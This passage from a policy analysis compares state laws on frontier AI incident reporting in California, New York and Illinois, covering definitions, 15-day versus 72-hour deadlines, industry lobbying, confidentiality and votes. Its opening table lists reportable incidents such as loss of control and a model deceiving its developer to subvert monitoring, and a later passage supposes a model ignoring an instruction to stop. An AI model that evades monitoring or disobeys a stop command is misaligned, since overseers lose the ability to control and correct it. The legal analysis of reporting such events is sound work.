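| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
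| Deception of the developer | Any that subverts controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, but only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The committee's September analysis lists the new requirement of actual harm among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", but does not identify which company or association had asked for it. In its printed arguments, the coalition asked for clearer triggers and a narrower idea of catastrophic risk, but it did not ask legislators to exclude stolen weights unless someone was hurt.

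These changes dealt with over-reporting by excluding the contractor, the trivial lie, and every incident involving a smaller model. But they did much less about vagueness. Unauthorized access to a file was already one of the clearer parts of the definition, and legislators added one of the hardest to interpret, "materially increased catastrophic risk." They could instead have excluded the contractor by requiring that someone copy or alter a frontier model's weights.

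In July the committee had also secured a provision that would have made reporting more burdensome. A developer would have had to report the first time a model reached a danger threshold in its own safety protocol, such as a given level of skill at helping with biological weapons. This trigger would have been fairly clear because each company would have written its own thresholds, but it might also have tempted companies to set them high. The provision was no longer in the bill by September.

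### Models that other people have changed

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and retrain it. CalChamber's coalition argued in July 2025 that reporting what happens afterwards is "infeasible for a developer who does not control the AI system involved".

Suppose a medical supplier downloads a frontier model and retrains it to adjust drug pumps, and a patient is injured when the model fails to follow a nurse's command. The supplier has the logs, but the original developer may first hear of the accident from a newspaper and cannot check whether its own training or the supplier's changes caused the failure.

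SB 1047 defined the scope of incident reporting better than SB 53, the law that replaced it, because its reporting duty would not have covered a copy that the supplier controlled. SB 53's reporting section has no such limit. In September 2025 the coalition again asked legislators to state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, but the enacted text does not include that statement.

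After reading the newspaper story, the original developer would have to decide whether the retrained copy still counts as one of its frontier models. The coalition was right that the bill should have settled this.

Its proposed exclusion, however, would have exempted the original developer, and companies that only use or adapt a model usually have no duty to report, so nobody would have had to tell the state about the patient. Legislators could have required the original developer to send a brief notice when it learned of such an incident, without expecting it to investigate. They could also have put the duty to report on the company that changed the model.

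### Cost, smaller companies and duplicate filings

The coalition warned of "high compliance costs" in 2024 and "substantial compliance costs" in 2025. The passages that the committee printed give no figure for these costs and don't separate the cost of reporting from the cost of the other duties. Writing the report should be cheap, since the form has only four items. Monitoring models well enough to notice an incident, and paying lawyers to decide whether it qualifies, will cost more, though a careful company would pay for much of the monitoring anyway.

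Supporters usually replied that companies had already promised most of what the bills required. Senator Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", referring to commitments to test models and adopt safety protocols. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the bill's requirements, including the 15-day reports, would formalize what it and many other developers already did. Its examples were its published safety policy and its system cards (documents describing a model's abilities and limits), neither of which is an incident report to a state.

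A closer precedent is the commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at the White House in 2023. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, these companies agreed to share information with governments and one another, including on "attempts to circumvent safeguards". But that promise had no deadline, definition of an incident or penalty, so the reply is stronger for safety protocols than for reporting, where the laws added a real obligation.

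The trade groups' main complaint about SB 53's treatment of smaller companies was that the bill focused too much on large developers. They argued that it would therefore miss dangerous models from small ones, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The committee, however, worried about start-ups. In July it added a $100 million annual revenue threshold, which would have excused any company below it from reporting.

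The September version raised the revenue threshold to $500 million but stopped applying it to incident reports, so every frontier developer now has to file them. The coalition seems to have missed this, because its September letter described the bill as covering only models from companies above the threshold. The change may create more work for a young company with a small legal team, although such a company faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it fails to report.

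Anthropic and CalChamber also preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. Neither complained specifically about filing the same incident report several times, but this will become a practical problem in January 2027. Companies could send the same text to all three states, so the extra work would be checking each state's triggers and deadlines and updating several offices as the facts change.

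SB 53 addresses duplicate reporting through its clause on equivalent federal rules, which the Assembly committee thought might provide a framework for a national standard. Letting a developer satisfy California by submitting the report it wrote for Illinois would be a simpler way to remove the duplication, but the clause does not allow this.

### Trade secrets and security

Most confidentiality objections to SB 53 concerned documents that companies would have to publish or submit routinely. In July 2025, CalChamber's coalition objected to publishing detailed safety protocols, which at that stage had to describe how a company protects its unreleased model weights. It compared this to a bank posting the location of its security cameras online. The coalition also asked for wider powers to redact confidential business information. These are serious objections to public documents, but they apply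 less directly to incident reports, which go to a government office.

SB 1047 had given companies more reason to worry about incident reports themselves, because its March and June 2024 drafts directed the Frontier Model Division to publish the reports it received in anonymized form. There were so few frontier developers that an account of how someone stole a particular kind of model could have identified the company without naming it, and might have helped other thieves. Anthropic proposed abolishing the division in its July 2024 letter, but the reason it gave was the division's broad and unpredictable power over safety standards. Neither that letter nor the one to Newsom objected to the publication of incident reports.

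SB 53 addressed the trade-secret objection more directly, and its rules together answer it almost completely. The July 2025 committee amendments exempted incident reports from public-records requests and replaced publication of individual reports with an annual summary that combines them. According to the accompanying finding, reports might contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Developers also write the incident descriptions themselves, so they can leave out source code, the exact method of attack and anything else a competitor or hacker would want.

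Leaks are harder to rule out. The coalition warned in September 2025 that Cal OES would need "ironclad safeguards" against cybercriminals and foreign adversaries. The warning was about the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, which could describe weaknesses in a company's unreleased systems, but a detailed incident report would be just as attractive to a thief. The objection was fair. The September 5 text already restricted access to reports related to internal use, but it set no technical standard, such as encryption, and provided for no outside check of the agency's systems.

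A company might also fear that its report will become evidence against it. If it writes on the third day that its model ignored an instruction to stop, the injured technician could later use that statement in a lawsuit. Neither of Anthropic's 2024 letters mentions this objection, nor do the trade groups' arguments that the Assembly committee printed in 2025. It is arguably stronger than the trade-secrets objection, because a public-records exemption does not by itself prevent a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy of the report.

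Keeping AI developers' incident reports out of court, as CIRCIA does for reports of cyberattacks, would encourage franker reports but deprive people injured by the developers' models of evidence. A narrower rule could exclude the report itself but allow the underlying logs and messages as evidence, so that an injured person could still prove what happened.

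## Why did California choose 15 days and New York 72 hours?

Legislators in both states started with 72 hours. Senator Wiener included that limit in SB 1047 when he introduced it in February 2024, and New York's legislature passed the same limit in June 2025. But by July 2025, Wiener's second bill allowed 15 days. That December, Governor Hochul proposed 15 days for New York too. Legislators persuaded her to keep 72 hours, but New York's final law applied the deadline to California's much shorter list of incidents.

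### How SB 1047 got its 72 hours

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on February 7, would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to receive incident reports. DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024), a law firm's summary from February 20, gives the deadline as 72 hours. Legislators first amended the bill on March 20, so the 72-hour deadline must have been in the original text.

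By April 8, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) required developers to report an incident "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", and no later than 72 hours after learning of it or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that it had occurred. A company that understood on the first day what had happened might therefore have broken the law by waiting until the third. The final text, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), omits the quoted wording, so developers could have used the full 72 hours.

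The drafts contain no explanation for the 72-hour deadline, but Wiener probably borrowed from data-breach rules. The drafts share a phrase about expediency with California's data-breach law, and Europe's GDPR had already made 72 hours a familiar limit for reporting breaches.

A fast report would have suited the Frontier Model Division's planned role in emergencies. Under the April draft, the division would have issued guidance on which AI incidents could amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. It would also have appointed a committee to advise the governor on when to declare an emergency. The California Legislature's June 5 draft kept both tasks.

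A later version of the bill placed the division in the Government Operations Agency, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Wiener removed it on August 15 in response to advice from industry, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In the final text, reports went to the Attorney General, who could investigate a theft or sue a developer but had no comparable role in planning for emergencies.

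The 72-hour limit remained through ten sets of amendments, but it became harder for a developer to work out within that time whether an incident had occurred. In the February draft, any unauthorized access to a covered model's weights was an incident. By August, the developer also had to decide whether the access demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The narrower duty helped companies but took longer to apply, and legislators did not extend the deadline.

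### Where did 15 days come from?

Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 does not explain the change. The long extract from his veto message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in July 2025 does not mention incident reporting. In it, he objects that the bill covered only the largest models, ignored how developers and users deployed them, and lacked an empirical basis.

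After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group recommended requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to report them voluntarily. The passages on reporting that the committee quotes do not give a number of days.

SB 53 had the 15-day limit by July 8, 2025. The committee's analysis of that version still listed the bill's subject as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers" (CalCompute was a proposed public computing cluster), which suggests that the reporting duty was a recent addition.

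Anthropic is the most likely source of California's 15-day limit. It had asked for 15 days in its July 2024 letter about SB 1047, and Wiener wrote both that bill and SB 53. The committee also drew on Anthropic's ideas when it added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 in July 2025, noting that the company had recently mentioned the same figure in a proposal for transparency rules. But the committee did not credit Anthropic, or anyone else, with the 15-day limit in either of its two analyses of SB 53.

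California's 15-day deadline may also have come from medicine. The working group called its proposal "adverse event reporting", a term familiar from drug safety, and compared it with systems that collect reports of medical complications and equipment failures. Drug regulators commonly allow 15 days to report serious reactions, so a drafter following that model could have chosen the same deadline without consulting an AI company. Anthropic's request is the simpler explanation because it concerned the same duty in the bill's predecessor, but both could be true.

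CalChamber's coalition is a less likely source. Its letters asked for flexibility beyond 15 days and did not claim the limit as a concession.

### How the committee answered the 72-hour question

California's legislators knew that New York had chosen a shorter deadline. In its July analysis, the committee compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act, which had passed a month earlier. It asked whether an effective response required prompt reporting, and whether the Attorney General, who would have received the reports under that version of the bill, was the right official to deal with an imminent threat.

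Wiener agreed to amendments that separated emergencies from other incidents rather than copying New York's 72-hour deadline. A developer would have to tell an appropriate authority about an imminent danger within 24 hours, and would still have 15 days to report to the Attorney General. The committee reasoned that the police could respond in ways the Attorney General might not be able to.

The best-documented part of California's choice is legislators' consideration of whether 15 days was too slow. They decided it was too slow only for emergencies, for which even 72 hours would be a long time. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it overlooks incidents that are still developing and do not yet threaten anyone's life.

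The committee gave the example of a developer discovering that its model had helped someone make a biological weapon. The developer would have an obvious reason to call the police, but if nobody had used the weapon yet, the case might not have fit any of the categories in the July definition. The committee repeated the example in September, after legislators had narrowed the definition further.

The July amendment also required developers to disclose an imminent danger "as soon as practicable", and within 24 hours at most. The enacted law kept the 24-hour limit but dropped "as soon as practicable". Both of Wiener's bills therefore lost similar wording before their final versions.

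The annual summaries came from the same set of amendments. The committee worried that if only the Attorney General saw the reports, other officials who could respond to a risk might never hear of it. It therefore required a yearly public summary and let the Attorney General share individual reports with the governor, the Legislature and other agencies. Under the July plan, one document would cover incidents, whistleblowers' reports and auditors' findings. By September, legislators had dropped the audits and assigned the incident summary to one office and the summary of whistleblowers' reports to the Attorney General.

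### A new recipient with the old deadline

The September 5 version of SB 53 sent incident reports to Cal OES, the state's emergency office. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists many changes made in response to opponents, but it does not list or explain this one. The same round of amendments removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covered, so the change may have been part of a wider effort to reduce that office's role. Lawmakers may also simply have thought it sensible to send reports of dangerous incidents to an emergency agency.

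Sending reports to Cal OES instead of the Attorney General weakened the case for 15 days. In July, the committee had defended separate deadlines partly by arguing that the Attorney General was poorly placed to respond quickly, but Cal OES coordinates emergency responses. The September analysis nevertheless repeated the July argument almost word for word, replacing the Attorney General with Cal OES as the office that might not be able to respond as well as the police.

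Legislators also added a finding to *California SB 53* (2025) that timely reporting is essential to keeping authorities "promptly informed" of risks to public safety. New York later included much the same finding in a law with a 72-hour limit. Because the two findings are worded so similarly, they cannot explain why California chose 15 days or why New York chose 72 hours.

### The December negotiation in New York

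The RAISE Act kept SB 1047's 72-hour deadline and much of its reporting clause. The New York legislature passed the bill on June 12, 2025, almost four weeks before the July 8 version of SB 53, so its sponsors probably had no 15-day text from California to consider. By the time Hochul had to decide on the bill, Newsom had signed SB 53 into law.

Hochul opened the talks with a rewrite that was almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Her version gave developers 15 days to report an incident and required a report only once one had definitely happened. The talks seemed stuck at first because the governor treated her proposal as a best offer and legislators would not accept such a weakened bill.

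The December deal kept California's text as the base but restored the 72-hour limit and the reasonable-belief trigger. The trigger may matter more than the limit, since a deadline that runs from confirmation lets a slow investigation delay the report. Route Fifty assumes that "discovering" in California's statute means confirming. The statute does not settle this, but New York's legislators had good reason to avoid the ambiguity.

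They also won similar changes. Developers would have to describe in "detail" how they "handle" risks, whereas California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" risks. New York would also create an office with broader authority than California's. Most of these changes were small edits to California's text, and changing the deadline took only a new number and a few extra words.

The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, presented the result as both a victory over industry and a compromise with the governor. According to Route Fifty, Bores said the deal went beyond SB 53 and showed that California's law was "merely a first step", whereas some in industry had portrayed it as the upper limit. A shorter deadline was useful for making that case because 72 hours is obviously stricter than 15 days.

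### What New York gave up

S8828, the bill that carried out the deal, replaced the June 2025 text's risk-based definition of an incident with California's mostly harm-based one. It also added California's 24-hour track.

The result was roughly a trade of scope for speed, but the two sides do not seem to have negotiated it that way. Hochul's first offer already replaced the whole bill with California's text, including its narrow definition of an incident, and legislators then won back what they could. Route Fifty reports that they failed to recover the computing-cost test and the ban on releasing unsafe models. It does not mention the definition, so it is unclear how hard anyone fought for the wider one.

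Suppose a thief copies a frontier model's weights on March 1 and the developer finds out the same day. On June 1, someone uses the stolen copy to injure a person, and the developer learns of it immediately. The theft raises the risk of a critical harm.

| Rule | Report due |
|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | March 4 |
| Hochul's opening proposal | June 16 |
| S8828 | June 4 |
| A hypothetical law with the June 2025 definition and a 15-day limit | March 16 |

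The shorter deadline that legislators won brought the report forward by 12 days, but the narrower definition delayed it by three months. A law with the original definition and California's slower deadline would have warned officials 11 weeks before the injury, so for near misses the definition mattered much more than the deadline.

The result looks better for incidents that begin with an injury, such as the laboratory burn. New York's officials should hear about the burn well before California's must be told.

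### How Illinois combined the two

When the Illinois Senate amended and passed SB 315 in May 2026, legislators could copy from two finished laws. They took the four kinds of incident that California and New York shared, New York's 72-hour deadline, and the separate 24-hour deadline that California had created and New York had adopted.

They also removed some of the doubt in both models by making reasonable belief the only trigger and omitting the "subject to" clause. Illinois also sends ordinary reports to both an emergency agency and the Attorney General. California had tried these two kinds of recipient one at a time.

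The wording shows what Illinois borrowed but not who insisted on it. Senators adopted four floor amendments on the day they passed the bill, and the official record of those votes does not explain why they chose the deadline. The simplest inference is that the drafters compared the two laws and usually took the stricter or clearer version of the reporting clause. They did not do the same for the definition of an incident, although New York's original bill had a stricter one.

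| Text | Ordinary deadline | Trigger | 24-hour track |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | As soon as possible, and within 72 hours | Knowledge or reasonable belief | No |
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | 72 hours | Knowledge or reasonable belief | No |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 72 hours | Knowledge or reasonable belief | No |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | 15 days | Discovery | No |
| SB 53, as enacted | 15 days | Discovery | Yes |
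| Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | 15 days | Confirmed incident | Presumably, as in SB 53 |
| S8828, March 2026 | 72 hours | Determination or reasonable belief | Yes |
| SB 315, as enacted | 72 hours | Reasonable belief | Yes |

### Which explanation fits best?

The governors' preferences alone cannot explain the different deadlines. Hochul's documented preference was 15 days, so New York would have the same deadline as California if she had got her way. Newsom vetoed a bill with a 72-hour deadline and later signed one with 15 days, but the bills differed in so many larger ways that his decisions are weak evidence of his view on the deadline.

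Timing explains more. New York's legislature had already passed a 72-hour rule when California's 15-day rule became law, so in December the sponsors were defending a deadline that both chambers had approved. If they had started drafting in the autumn of 2025, they might well have begun with SB 53 and had to argue for a shorter deadline. The dates are documented, but their effect on the bargaining is an inference.

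The sponsors' priorities also differed. Gounardes and Bores openly wanted a law stronger than California's. Wiener had just lost a bill to a veto and presumably wanted one that Newsom would sign and at least one major developer would support. Accepting a deadline that Anthropic had already requested would have helped with both and given up little, especially once the 24-hour track covered emergencies. No statement from Wiener confirms this reasoning.

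A wish for uniform rules explains why the states agree on so much else, and Hochul's near-copy of SB 53 is strong evidence that she wanted New York to match California. But matching California would have meant a 15-day deadline, so this wish can explain the split only by explaining why legislators concentrated on the deadline. A company can meet a shorter deadline by sending the same report sooner, whereas a wider definition of a reportable incident would require it to report events that California doesn't require it to report. The deadline was therefore one of the easier places for New York, and later Illinois, to be stricter than California while keeping most of California's law.

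## Why did incident reporting survive when other duties were removed?

Incident reporting is one of the few parts of SB 1047 that California, New York and Illinois all later enacted. Published safety plans and whistleblower protection also survived. None of the three laws requires developers to be able to shut a model down completely or bans the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. By August 2024 few people objected to reporting, which is the simplest explanation for its survival. But more had objected in April, and trade associations complained about reporting again in 2025.

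### What critics attacked in 2024

In April 2024, CalChamber listed incident reporting among its four main concerns about SB 1047. It objected that the bill would require developers to report certain "unsafe behavior" by a model without defining "unsafe". It also argued that a company that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor everything other people do with them.

CalChamber's August floor alert did not mention incident reporting. It concentrated on liability for other people's misuse, the "kill switch", and the requirement that cloud-computing companies collect information about their customers. By then, legislators had removed the "unsafe behavior" wording and limited the reporting duty to copies of a model that the developer controlled. The coalition may have left the duty out because these changes resolved its main complaints, or because a short leaflet had room only for larger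 objections.

OpenAI (2024) did not mention incident reporting either when it wrote to Senator Wiener that August. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and it cited the bill's safety protocols, the Attorney General's enforcement role and the planned Board of Frontier Models as examples of state provisions that touched on national security. Wiener's claim that the company had not criticized any provision was therefore a little too strong, but OpenAI's opposition had little to do with reporting.

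In July, Anthropic had blamed much of the opposition on three groups of provisions: enforcement before any harm had occurred, new state agencies with vague mandates, and extras such as pricing rules that did little to prevent catastrophes. Incident reporting was in none of these groups.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) criticized the bill's overall design more than its individual duties. His main complaint was that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system while exempting smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He mentioned the new board without criticizing it, and he agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face "severe consequences". He did not mention incident reporting, but this is poor evidence that he approved of it, because he also did not mention the audit and shutdown requirements, which California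 then dropped.

| Duty in SB 1047 | Criticism in 2024 | Veto message | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Prominent in April, slight by August | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | Some, mainly from Anthropic | Not mentioned | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Shutdown capability | Heavy | Not mentioned | No | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Heavy, mostly through attacks on liability and "reasonable care" | At most implied by "stringent standards" | No | No | No |
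| Penalties | Heavy | Supported in principle | Yes, but lower | Yes, but lower | Yes, but lower |
| New state board | Heavy | Named, not criticized | No | No board, but a new office | No |

Sources disagree about whether New York requires an audit. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that the state requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under the law. Crowell finds no audit duty in New York or California, as does MultiState in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

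Most of the duties that critics attacked hardest were removed. Penalties are an exception, presumably because a law without them would be hard to enforce. Audits fit the pattern least well, since they drew less criticism in 2024 than penalties or the board, yet California and New York left them out and Illinois brought them back.

### What the governor's experts recommended

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern frontier AI. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had warned that SB 1047 would stifle innovation, in an article that CalChamber (2024) publicized. Opponents of the bill would have found it hard to dismiss her group as biased against the industry.

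*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was finished in June 2025, after a March draft received more than 60 comments. It takes no position on any bill, but it has a chapter on "adverse event reporting", a system in which companies, and sometimes users, tell the government about harm and other unintended outcomes once a model is in use.

They expected four benefits:

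- Officials would learn about harms that nobody had thought to look for.
- Companies would fix some problems before they caused an expensive accident.
- Government and industry could spot patterns and respond to them together.
- The system would cost less than other kinds of regulation, because a company pays only when it has something to report.

The evidence for incident reporting came almost entirely from outside AI, including the reporting of aircraft accidents, vehicle defects, vaccine reactions and cyberattacks. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that such systems can prevent costly incidents and recalls, but they had no comparable results for AI. Some of them had also helped write the earlier federal advisory committee recommendation that their list of benefits built on, so the two documents are not independent support.

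They also acknowledged problems with reporting. Some evidence suggests that few people report adverse vaccine reactions even when the law requires it. Reviewing reports also takes staff and money. Running the federal cyber-incident system for ten years is estimated to cost billions of dollars, although they thought the benefits would probably be far greater. They suggested that reporting works best when companies and regulators both want to know about a risk, or when the law gives companies some protection in return for a report.

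Wiener rewrote SB 53 a few weeks after the final report appeared. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have given him the "green light" to do so. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its September analysis that the bill was meant to implement the report's recommendations, and it quoted the passage favoring mandatory reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users.

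The experts also advised the state to start with "a tightly defined set of harms", so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, used nearly the same phrase to defend the bill. But the experts also wanted officials to review the reports regularly and revise the criteria in response, and they suggested that legislators consider letting agencies widen the criteria. SB 53 has the narrow definition but no procedure for widening it, because its yearly review does not cover that definition.

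The report clearly helped by giving Wiener a proposal from the governor's own experts. The governor had commissioned the work and would have had some trouble rejecting its main ideas. Even the bill's opponents treated the report as an authority, quoting it to argue against the revenue threshold and the duty to send Cal OES regular summaries of risk from internal use.

The experts' support for incident reporting cannot explain why that duty in particular survived. They also argued for independent evaluation of models, and the committee noted that SB 53's audit provision was in line with that argument. Legislators evidently felt free to ignore parts of the report, since they cut the audits anyway and kept a revenue threshold after the experts had advised against generic thresholds of that kind.

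### Why reporting may have been easier to accept

A company can file an incident report without changing its product or its launch date. Some of SB 1047's other duties, including the release ban and an earlier version of the audit requirement, could have kept a model off the market. Under the amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in June 2024, a developer would have needed an accredited auditor's certificate before using or releasing a covered model. By August, as Anthropic read the bill, developers had to undergo audits but did not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

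Statements by the companies and sponsors support this explanation. Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that Wiener described the new bill as a move from liability toward transparency. It also quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who called transparency one of the AI policy ideas "with the most consensus behind it".

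Incident reporting probably survived because it leaves the company in charge of its own safety decisions. An auditor judges whether the company has done enough, and a regulator with the power to ban a release can overrule the company. An official who receives an incident report learns what happened but gains no new power to tell the company what to do about it. Concern about delaying releases is a weaker explanation, because legislators also removed the audits in the July 2025 version of SB 53. Those audits would have started only in 2030 and checked compliance with a law that did not ban any release, so they would have delayed nothing for years.

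The dispute over audits in Illinois supports this broader version. Ninia Linero of TechNet told a committee there that the bill would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations", as Dougherty reported. The audit that passed is mild. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, said that it checks only whether a company is complying with its own safety framework, even if the framework is too weak.

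The laws cover very few companies. Crowell says that only a handful of models currently exceed 10^26 operations, although analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The small number of companies covered may help explain why frontier AI bills passed at all, but not why reporting outlasted the shutdown requirement, which would have applied to a similarly small group. Under the enacted laws, reporting applies to more companies than most other duties do, because developers below the revenue threshold must report too.

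Familiarity probably made incident reporting easier to draft and defend, but it doesn't explain why reporting survived when duties such as outside audits did not. Legislators and lawyers already knew incident reporting from medicine, aviation and data breaches, so sponsors had working examples to point to. But outside audits are just as familiar, since large companies have their accounts audited every year.

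Confidentiality cannot explain why incident reporting had almost disappeared from the main criticisms of SB 1047 by August 2024, because that bill had no specific public-records exemption for incident reports. The exemption came a year later, in SB 53. It may have headed off a complaint that companies would otherwise have made, particularly once officials also began to receive summaries of risks from internal use.

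Companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Senator Wiener presented SB 53 as a way of making such commitments enforceable. After the veto, his office had quoted him as saying that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public". Two opponents, OpenAI and CalChamber's coalition, had cited the same commitments in August 2024 as part of their case for leaving the subject to the federal government. The commitments were a much closer precedent for published safety frameworks than for incident reporting.

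If a law requires a report only after someone has been hurt, most companies can expect to file very few. The changes to SB 53 suggest that this mattered. After legislators narrowed the definition in September 2025, the trade groups still objected to the inflexible deadline, but the part of their letter that the Assembly committee printed did not repeat their July complaint about vague triggers.

### Where companies resisted

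The record contains more resistance than the August 2024 letters suggest, though little of it was aimed at having a reporting duty at all.

OpenAI's position on SB 53 is unclear. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes SB 53 as a law the company "once opposed", but the only detail it gives is that OpenAI did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not list OpenAI among the bill's supporters or opponents in September 2025. Nathan Calvin, who followed the company's conduct during the debate, found its later claim to have supported the law "a little funny".

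A company can also object through a trade association without putting its name to a letter. CalChamber's coalition said in its August 2024 alert that many of its members had signed the White House commitments, so it evidently spoke for some frontier developers. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 or demanded changes included CalChamber, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association. Anthropic was the only major frontier developer the committee listed under its own name.

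In New York, companies only partly got the reporting clause they wanted. Technology lobbyists persuaded the governor's side to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, arguing that businesses need uniform rules, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. The sponsors then won some stronger terms for incident reports, including the 72-hour deadline. After the deal, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) identified reporting speed as one of the critical remaining differences between the two laws.

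This fight over reporting shows that companies cared about the terms. But even Hochul's opening proposal, which was much closer to what the industry wanted, required developers to report incidents. Both sides seem to have assumed that the law would include some reporting duty.

The federal government posed a larger threat. About a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order intended to override state AI laws. According to Crowell, it directed the Federal Communications Commission to start considering a federal reporting standard for AI models that would displace the states' rules. Crowell doubted the commission could do this without clear authority from Congress. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, later wrote that some of the companies now asking for regulation had pushed to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

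If that push had succeeded, it could have eliminated incident reporting along with everything else. It targeted state regulation of AI in general, so it doesn't show that companies disliked reporting more than other duties. The order's drafters were interested in a federal reporting standard, which suggests that they found disclosure more acceptable than other kinds of regulation, although such a standard need not include incident reports.

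### Company positions and votes

Anthropic and OpenAI both became more supportive of the legislation as the bills changed. Anthropic would not support SB 1047 in July 2024, a month later thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and endorsed SB 53 in 2025. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later backed the New York law. Both companies supported Illinois's SB 315 throughout its passage, according to Capitol News Illinois, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing.

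By 2026, a developer's support for a bill with incident reporting was weak evidence that it had come round to the idea, because large developers already had to report incidents in California and would soon have to do so in New York. A third law with the same definition and New York's deadline added little work, and it strengthened the case for a single national approach. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the three states could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI was willing to accept the new audit requirement in pursuit of that goal, so its support in Illinois is even weaker evidence of its view of the reporting clause.

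The votes were lopsided:

| Bill | Vote | What legislators were voting on |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Senate 32–1, 2024 | An early version, before mandatory audits |
| SB 53 | Senate 37–0, 2025 | A version from before the July rewrite |
| SB 53 | Senate 29–8 and Assembly 45–7, September 2025 | The final text |
| S8828 (New York) | Senate 58–1, January 2026 | Changes to a law the governor had already signed |
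| SB 315 (Illinois) | Senate 52–5 and House 110–0, May 2026 | The final text, including audits |

The first figure is from the June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final SB 53 votes are from Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, and the New York vote is from AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

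These numbers cannot measure support for incident reporting, because legislators voted on whole bills. SB 1047 did better in its first Senate vote than SB 53 did in its last, although SB 1047 had far more demanding duties and was vetoed. Wiener probably added the reporting duty to SB 53 only in July, in which case the earlier 37–0 vote was not a vote on reporting. The final vote on SB 53 was less one-sided, but the July rewrite had added safety frameworks and penalties along with reporting, and legislators could have opposed the bill over any of these.

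New York's 58–1 vote is even harder to interpret. S8828 mostly made an existing law easier on companies, so senators who disliked AI regulation had good reason to vote for it, and those who wanted the stricter June 2025 text had a reason to vote against it.

The five Illinois senators who voted no were all Republicans, but nothing in Dougherty's account connects their votes to the reporting clause. In the House, all 110 members who voted supported the bill, even though TechNet had criticized its audit requirement in committee the week before. Illinois's vote totals would therefore probably look much the same if companies had also objected to incident reporting.

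### Did a weaker duty win acceptance?

Incident reporting may have survived partly because legislators narrowed its scope. Trade groups' complaints about that scope faded twice after legislators had narrowed it, between April and August 2024 and between July and September 2025. Anthropic announced its endorsement of SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days after the version with the narrower definition appeared. The timing suggests that the narrower definition helped win the endorsement, but the same amendments also removed audits and cut the maximum penalty by 90%, and either change may have mattered more to the company.

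Anthropic's earlier letters suggest that it did not need such a narrow definition. In 2024 it asked for a longer reporting deadline and for small changes to the definition of critical harm, such as an exclusion for authorized military operations. It did not ask legislators to exempt thefts of model weights that had not yet led to injury. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act also show that a broad duty to report could pass a legislature. Neither became law in that form, but both also contained a release ban, which drew much more opposition.

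Far fewer events have to be reported under SB 53, but the bill strengthened the duty in another respect by adding the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. It may also have made it easier to fine a company for not reporting. According to the committee's summary, SB 1047's large penalties applied when a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk, so a company that concealed a harmless near miss would probably have faced a court order at most. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for the failure to report itself.

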